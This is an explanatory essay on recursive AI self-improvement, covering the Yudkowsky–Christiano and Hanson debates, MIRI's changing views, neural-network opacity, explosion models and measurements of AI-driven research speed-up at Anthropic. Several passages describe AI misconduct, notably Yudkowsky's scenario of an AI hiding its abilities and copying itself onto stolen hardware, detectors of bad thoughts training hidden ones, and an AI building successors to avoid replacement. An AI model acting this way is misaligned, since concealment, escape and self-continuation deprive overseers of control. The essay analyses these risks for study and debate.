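Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he had always presented self-improvement as a way for AGI to go much further once it was advanced enough, and never as the way for AI to reach human-level generality. His earlier writing only partly supports this. In 2002 he said that a system needs considerable intelligence before it can help to build itself. But in 2008 he ruled out the possibility that programmers could smoothly improve an AI to human level and somewhat beyond if it did little self-modification. In September 2021 he could imagine something close to this, and referred to old tricks he had thought necessary.

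### Christiano's smoother rise

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected AI to transform the world without a sudden jump. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double in four years before it first doubled in one. Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

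In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay at length. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, somebody will have built a mediocre one, and people will use it because it is useful. He expected that at some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone. Doubling the pace again might then take six months, and the next doubling three months.

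On this view, AI overtakes human researchers when its contribution equals theirs, so progress at that point should be about as fast as people have already made it. Christiano estimated that AI would then take about a year to double its impact. He asked why an AI would have to be able to double its abilities in ten seconds before it overtook people. He pointed out that cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast, without first having to be infinitely fast.

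Christiano also thought that heavy investment would leave less room for surprises, because sudden progress is easier in areas where nobody has spent much money. An AGI project would have to compete with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. If some sum could pay for an AI able to take over the world, he argued, half of it would probably have paid for a hugely profitable one six months earlier, and somebody would have built it. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how much DeepMind's game-playing programs broke from the trend. In a later conversation in the series, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to this point, and Christiano asked whether neural networks had caused any noticeable jump in a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

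Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the human brain. By his estimate chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech", but they don't get 10 percent of the way to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, so usefulness could jump when a change made for other reasons happened to help. He expected AI developers to get usefulness more gradually because they aim at it directly. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a small change in design can open up many domains at once. He also thought world output was a poor warning sign, because regulation would keep most inventions out of the economy until an AI was powerful enough to get around the rules.

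On self-improvement, Yudkowsky returned to the nuclear reactor analogy from his 2013 paper. He said there was a huge difference in behaviour between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. Over 10,000 rounds, the first shrinks a reaction to about one part in 22,000, while the second makes it grow about 22,000-fold. By analogy, a slight change in an AI's design can decide whether its self-improvement dies out or keeps growing.

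This is a sound objection to the idea that gradual progress in design always has gradual effects, but it does not show how fast those effects would be. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction needs nearly 700 rounds to double. If each round took a month, as it might when an AI has to train a successor, a doubling would take 58 years. An explosion within weeks requires a much higher factor or much shorter rounds. Christiano's curve is also explosive. If his intervals of six months, three months and so on kept halving, they would add up to a year. The two men disagreed mainly about how much useful, visible AI the world would see before growth became steep.

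Yudkowsky sketched one way the steep part might begin, though he stressed that it was only one possibility. In his scenario, DeepMind uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs, then has the next version work on its own design. The redesigned AI is better at the job, so the company gives it ten times the computing time. Eventually it becomes general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities, and it builds a secret version of itself elsewhere on stolen hardware.

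The story works even if the AI never reads its own weights, because at each stage it could design and train a new system. But Yudkowsky introduced it by saying that humans lack "access to and documentation of our own source code", which suggests that he thought an AI would have both. A trained network could have access to its weights, but nobody has documented what they do.

Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's views would have given bad predictions for 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky agreed that he had been wrong about those years, but said this was only because progress had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than he had predicted. The two later forecast whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more, and Christiano put it below 8 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind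 reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's view of the pace of progress by about two to one, but it is almost no evidence about self-rewriting, because people had designed and trained both systems.

### Inscrutable matrices

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. MIRI hosts a later edition. In the first item, he cites AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed will limit AGI, and that by default people won't have time to react.

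Self-improvement is only a small part of the list. An AI might also become dangerous by building something smarter on machines it has hacked, designing nanotechnology or manipulating people. In the fifteenth item, Yudkowsky writes that fast gains in ability may break many of the conditions for safety at about the same time. His example is human evolution, which shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible. That worked fairly well until a late burst of technology produced contraception, among other things. The argument applies whether the gains come from an AI rewriting itself or from a larger training run.

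In several items, Yudkowsky argues that interpretability, research into what a network's internals represent and do, would help less than people hope. He calls a network's weights "giant inscrutable matrices" and says nobody knows what goes on inside them. We can't learn whether a network is planning to kill us from a picture of which words it attends to. Finding such a plan in a weak system would not show anyone how to build a strong system without one. Training a network against a detector of bad thoughts would partly train it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Even with perfect tools, he adds, the thoughts inside would probably be too alien to translate.

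By 2022 Yudkowsky assumed that an AI's thinking would be hidden, something he had asked designers to plan for in his 2001 tables. In those tables he also said that a network unable to read itself would find it hard to rewrite its own goals. *AGI Ruin* does not mention this, and none of its items treats opacity as something that would slow AI down. Two of them even assume that sufficiently advanced AIs could cooperate by reasoning about one another's code, if only in terms of probabilities. Yudkowsky does not explain how AIs would come to understand matrices that people find inscrutable. The programmer George Hotz, who debated him in August 2023, thought they differed on this point. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz expected AIs to stay inscrutable more or less forever and considered that a good thing.

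### Soares on the "big update"

A week after *AGI Ruin*, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, responded in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* to people who thought the institute had spent too long on the subject. Soares outlined the post and his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote it up, so the views are mainly Soares's. They wrote that the "big update" of the previous decade was that people "might be able to fumble their way to AGI" that can do drastic things before it has improved itself much.

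Soares thought the old argument still held. He wrote that around 2008 most people either ignored AGI or thought it would never get far beyond humans, and that recursive self-improvement showed it could. For him, the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would far surpass people, and that conclusion did not depend on anyone building a seed AI. He acknowledged that a seed AI had probably been Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning (training networks with many layers) took over the field. But he thought that guess was only a small part of why MIRI talked about self-improvement so much.

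A reviewer objected in a comment on the post that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI, which was indeed its original plan. Soares's account understates how much the seed AI was a practical goal as well as part of an argument. His distinction between the argument and the forecast still holds, because self-improvement could take an AI far beyond human level even if some other process brought it to that level.

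Soares was more willing to admit fault over deep learning. He called it a fair criticism that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning might go, and he credited people such as Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, with better predictions. In January 2015, Soares had given deep learning a 10 to 40 percent chance of leading to AGI. He thought Yudkowsky had expected small, clean systems that their designers understood, though not necessarily ones written entirely by hand. Yudkowsky had then been somewhat surprised that people found brute-force methods that worked while gaining so little understanding of intelligence.

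Unlike *AGI Ruin*, the post also recognises that a messy design could slow self-improvement down. Soares wrote that if the first AGI's mind is complicated and badly organised enough, it may work out how to kill everyone with nanotechnology before it works out how its own mind operates. This would delay the FOOM without making anyone safer, so his case for danger no longer depends on self-improvement coming first.

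### From proofs to a halt

MIRI's own work changed more slowly than its forecasts. After the papers on verified self-modification, its researchers looked for a formal description of an agent that would let people switch it off but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. *AGI Ruin* reports that they failed. In December 2020, MIRI announced that a newer line of research, begun in 2017 and kept mostly private, had also largely failed.

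In the anonymous chat of September 2021, Yudkowsky said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He wanted small groups of trusted researchers to run machine-learning experiments without publishing them, so that the results would not help others build AGI sooner. When someone suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, he asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be "if we all die at the end". He also worried that frightened governments would build AGI themselves.

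By January 2024 MIRI had taken up public persuasion after all. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would now come before technical research. MIRI had concluded that research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to agree to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI wanted the halt to last until people understood such systems far better, a reason for delay that Yudkowsky had not seen in 2021.

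Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AIs as grown rather than crafted, because engineers understand the training process but not the numbers it produces. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, the first chapter covers whether machines can become smarter than people and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling. Yudkowsky had argued with Hanson over much the same questions in 2008, when he still expected AI to rewrite its own source code.

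## Does a network's opacity to itself prevent rapid self-improvement?

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to find weaknesses in its own thinking and edit the code that caused them. A trained network can't do this, because its abilities are stored in weights that it understands no better than its engineers do. Critics of the FOOM argument conclude that a hard takeoff is less likely than he thought.

The argument starts from a difference between programs and networks. An ordinary program keeps its code apart from its data, so a programmer can improve a sorting function without knowing which names it will sort. A network's weights mix what it knows with how it uses that knowledge. Training keeps whatever reduces the network's errors and does not favour separate parts that could be replaced one at a time. Before changing one ability, an AI would have to find out what else the same weights do. To show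 that the change had left its goals intact, it might have to understand most of the network.

This opacity rules out the quick edits that were supposed to let a seed AI improve rapidly. An AI could still train a better network, but that can take months and cost anything from tens of millions to billions of dollars. Anyone who expected a hard takeoff because AI would rewrite its own code should have become less confident when the most capable AI systems turned out to be neural networks.

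Perhaps an AI could learn to predict what a change to its weights would do, much as AI systems have learned to predict how proteins fold. It would also have to know which changes help. Training identifies these changes by measuring the network's errors on examples and tracing them back to individual weights. An AI that edited its weights based on its understanding of them would have to do better than this efficient, automatic method, and nobody has shown that it could.

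Hanson (2022) drew a similar lesson in *Foom Update*, observing that the impressive new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". The best of them were also not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against one system racing ahead of all the others. One reader replied under his post that AI was already making it easier for people to improve AI, and called this "human-assisted FOOM". Hanson was right about the systems of 2022. AI has since taken over much of the work of building new AI, though not through the kind of self-reflection he meant.

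Some critics doubt that a network would find much to improve even if it could read itself. Engineers in a young field can make a design faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient all at once, but in a mature field, improving one quality makes another worse. If brains and large networks are already close to the point where such trade-offs are unavoidable, further progress has to come mainly from more hardware. AlphaGo Zero would then be a misleading example of rapid improvement, because Go is so simple that a small network can master it.

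The usual reply is that Einstein's brain had no more computing power than other people's, yet it produced far more physics. The critics also have to explain why humans could get so far ahead of chimpanzees if AI can't get as far ahead of humans. One answer is that language let people pool their knowledge, and that such a transition happens only once. But an AI that can copy everything it has learned into another machine would share knowledge much better than people do, so another transition is hard to rule out.

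### Building a successor

The main reply to the argument from opacity is that an AI can build a more capable successor without being able to read its own weights. Human engineers can't read weights either, but they have made networks much more capable, and an AI that equals them can do the same. On this view, weights resemble the machine code that a compiler produces from a program. Instead of editing machine code, programmers usually change the source code and compile it again.

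An AI researcher can read and change nearly everything that plays the part of source code for a network:

- the training code, which feeds examples to the network and adjusts its weights
- the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect
- the training data, including examples that other AIs have written
- the optimizer, the rule that decides how far each weight moves after an error
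- the prompts, search tools and other software around the finished model, including software that makes many copies work as a team

The one thing it can't do is go through the weights and improve them item by item.

AI is already very good at some of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model some code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3 times on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how wasteful the original code was, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training, and the comparison between models is more informative. The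 models' skill is close to the skill with code that Yudkowsky wanted for a seed AI, except that they apply it to the program that produces a network and not to the network itself.

### The length of a cycle

Compiling a program usually takes minutes, but training a leading model can occupy a large data centre for months. Before that, researchers have to run experiments to learn which changes are worth including. An AI with excellent ideas would still have to wait for the experiments and the training to finish.

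Suppose each version of an AI is 1.5 times as good at AI research as the version before. If building a version takes six months, the AI becomes 2.25 times as good in a year. If it takes one month, the AI becomes about 130 times as good. This comparison may overstate the advantage of the shorter cycle, since a month's work may bring a smaller gain than six months' work. But an AI that updated itself every week would need to improve by only about 1.6 percent each time to match the six-month cycle. Opacity therefore slows self-improvement mainly by preventing small, frequent updates to the network itself, though changes to the tools around it can still bring immediate gains.

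The cycle could get shorter. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a developer that makes training 30 times as efficient. The developer could use part of the gain to finish training in a third of the time, and the rest to make the system ten times as large. If each run were somewhat shorter than the last, training time would shrink towards zero. Experiments could also need less computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems that had used less than a thousandth as much.

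Results from small experiments don't always carry over to larger models, however. In one experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

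People can also slow the cycle. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If AI made 80 percent of the work instantaneous and left the other 20 percent unchanged, the whole would go only five times as fast.

### Forecasts of an explosion

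Whether faster research leads to still faster research depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers can run the AI twice as efficiently, so the same hardware holds two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each takes 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and a little over 1.1 months, and the times keep shrinking. In the model, infinitely many doublings then fit into eight months.

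Forethought expresses the difference as a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles in capability each time the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling in capability takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 3, the next few take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days, but software still improves roughly thirtyfold in the first year.

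The best historical estimate is for image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI put *r* at 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Its estimate for computer chess, which Yudkowsky had used in 2013 as evidence that software can improve a great deal, was only 0.8. Forethought raised the figures to allow for gains that these studies miss, such as new abilities, and arrived at 1 to 4 for AI software today. It then cut this range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed amount of hardware. That cut is a judgement, because the historical data come from years when researchers had more computing power every year. The final range also includes the dividing line, so the estimate makes an explosion plausible but doesn't show that it would happen.

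*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to the rest of the economy. It models research sectors that make one another more productive, while higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years, though real growth would reach physical limits first. The paper finds that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

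Six years is a long time by the standards of the 2008 debate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one. That pace could be dangerous, but it is much slower than reaching superintelligence in a week.

### What laboratories have measured

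By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

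Anthropic has since tried to measure AI's share of its research as a whole. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The share it led had been below 1 percent in February. The method has an obvious weakness, because a Claude model rated the contribution of Claude models. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how fast research proceeds, since the tasks left to people may be the ones that limit its speed.

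Choosing what to try next may be one of those tasks. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51 percent. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the human had done badly. When it repeated the test with 127 good human decisions, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

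Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who had written that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Better evidence came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

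METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

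Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Anthropic had its own reasons to present the speed-up carefully. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its indicators.

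The assessment still counts strongly against the idea that opacity prevents AI from speeding up AI research. The work Anthropic describes consists of writing code, running experiments and choosing between them, and a model can do all of it without reading any weights. But a rough doubling of pace is far short of a FOOM, and it could happen once and then stop. Such data may never provide a clear warning. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

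### Will networks stay opaque?

The argument from opacity also assumes that nobody will learn to read weights. A network's individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. In 2024 Anthropic researchers got around part of this problem by extracting millions of features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons, from the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Many of these features matched a single concept that people could recognise.

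But a list of features does not explain how a network combines them. Someone might know the job of every employee in a large company and still not know how the company makes decisions, let alone how to reorganise it. To redesign itself, a seed AI would need to know how its features work together. A good list of the parts might be enough for smaller repairs, which are what would shorten the cycle. A network could use any tool that lets people read it to read itself, if it had access to the tool and to its own weights.

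An AI could also get around the problem by building a different kind of system. Forethought suggests that if training became the bottleneck, a large workforce of automated AI researchers might move away from trained networks and design systems explicitly. Like the seed AI of 1999, the resulting system would have readable code, though a network would have written it. This is speculation, but if it happened, AI could stop being opaque to itself even if nobody ever learned to read large networks.

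### Could an AI trust its successor?

An AI that can't read its successor can't easily check what goals the successor will have. Yudkowsky's Gandhi knew what the pill would do to him, but an AI that trains a new network may not know how the network's goals will differ from its own. Some critics of FOOM therefore think that an AI with goals of its own would hold back until it had solved the problem that MIRI failed to solve. Anthropic allows for a version of this, in which models that can't make their successors safe are wise enough to stop development.

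This kind of restraint requires an AI that has stable goals, recognises the danger and can influence whether a successor is trained. At present, companies decide when to train a new model, and they don't need the old one's consent. Yudkowsky did not count on restraint either, since his default case in 2008 was an AI that lets its values drift. An AI that waited while its rivals trained successors would also fall behind, like the careful projects he worried about in 2013.

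A cautious AI could also improve without changing its weights, by running faster, acquiring more hardware, copying itself or writing better tools. It could decide whether to build a successor by expected value rather than wait for certainty, like the agents that Demski and colleagues describe. If it expected people to replace it soon, it might accept a considerable risk. Soares's argument about messy minds applies here too: an AI that put off improving itself could still be capable enough to kill everyone.

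Hanson saw little danger that the values of 2022's AI systems would drift. In *Foom Update* he wrote that these systems kept their values simple and very separate from everything else. This describes a training objective, which engineers write in a few lines of code, but it fits a finished language model less well, because the tendencies it learned in training lie in the same weights as its abilities. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. An AI that built successors despite this risk might lose its own goals as well as those its makers tried to give it.
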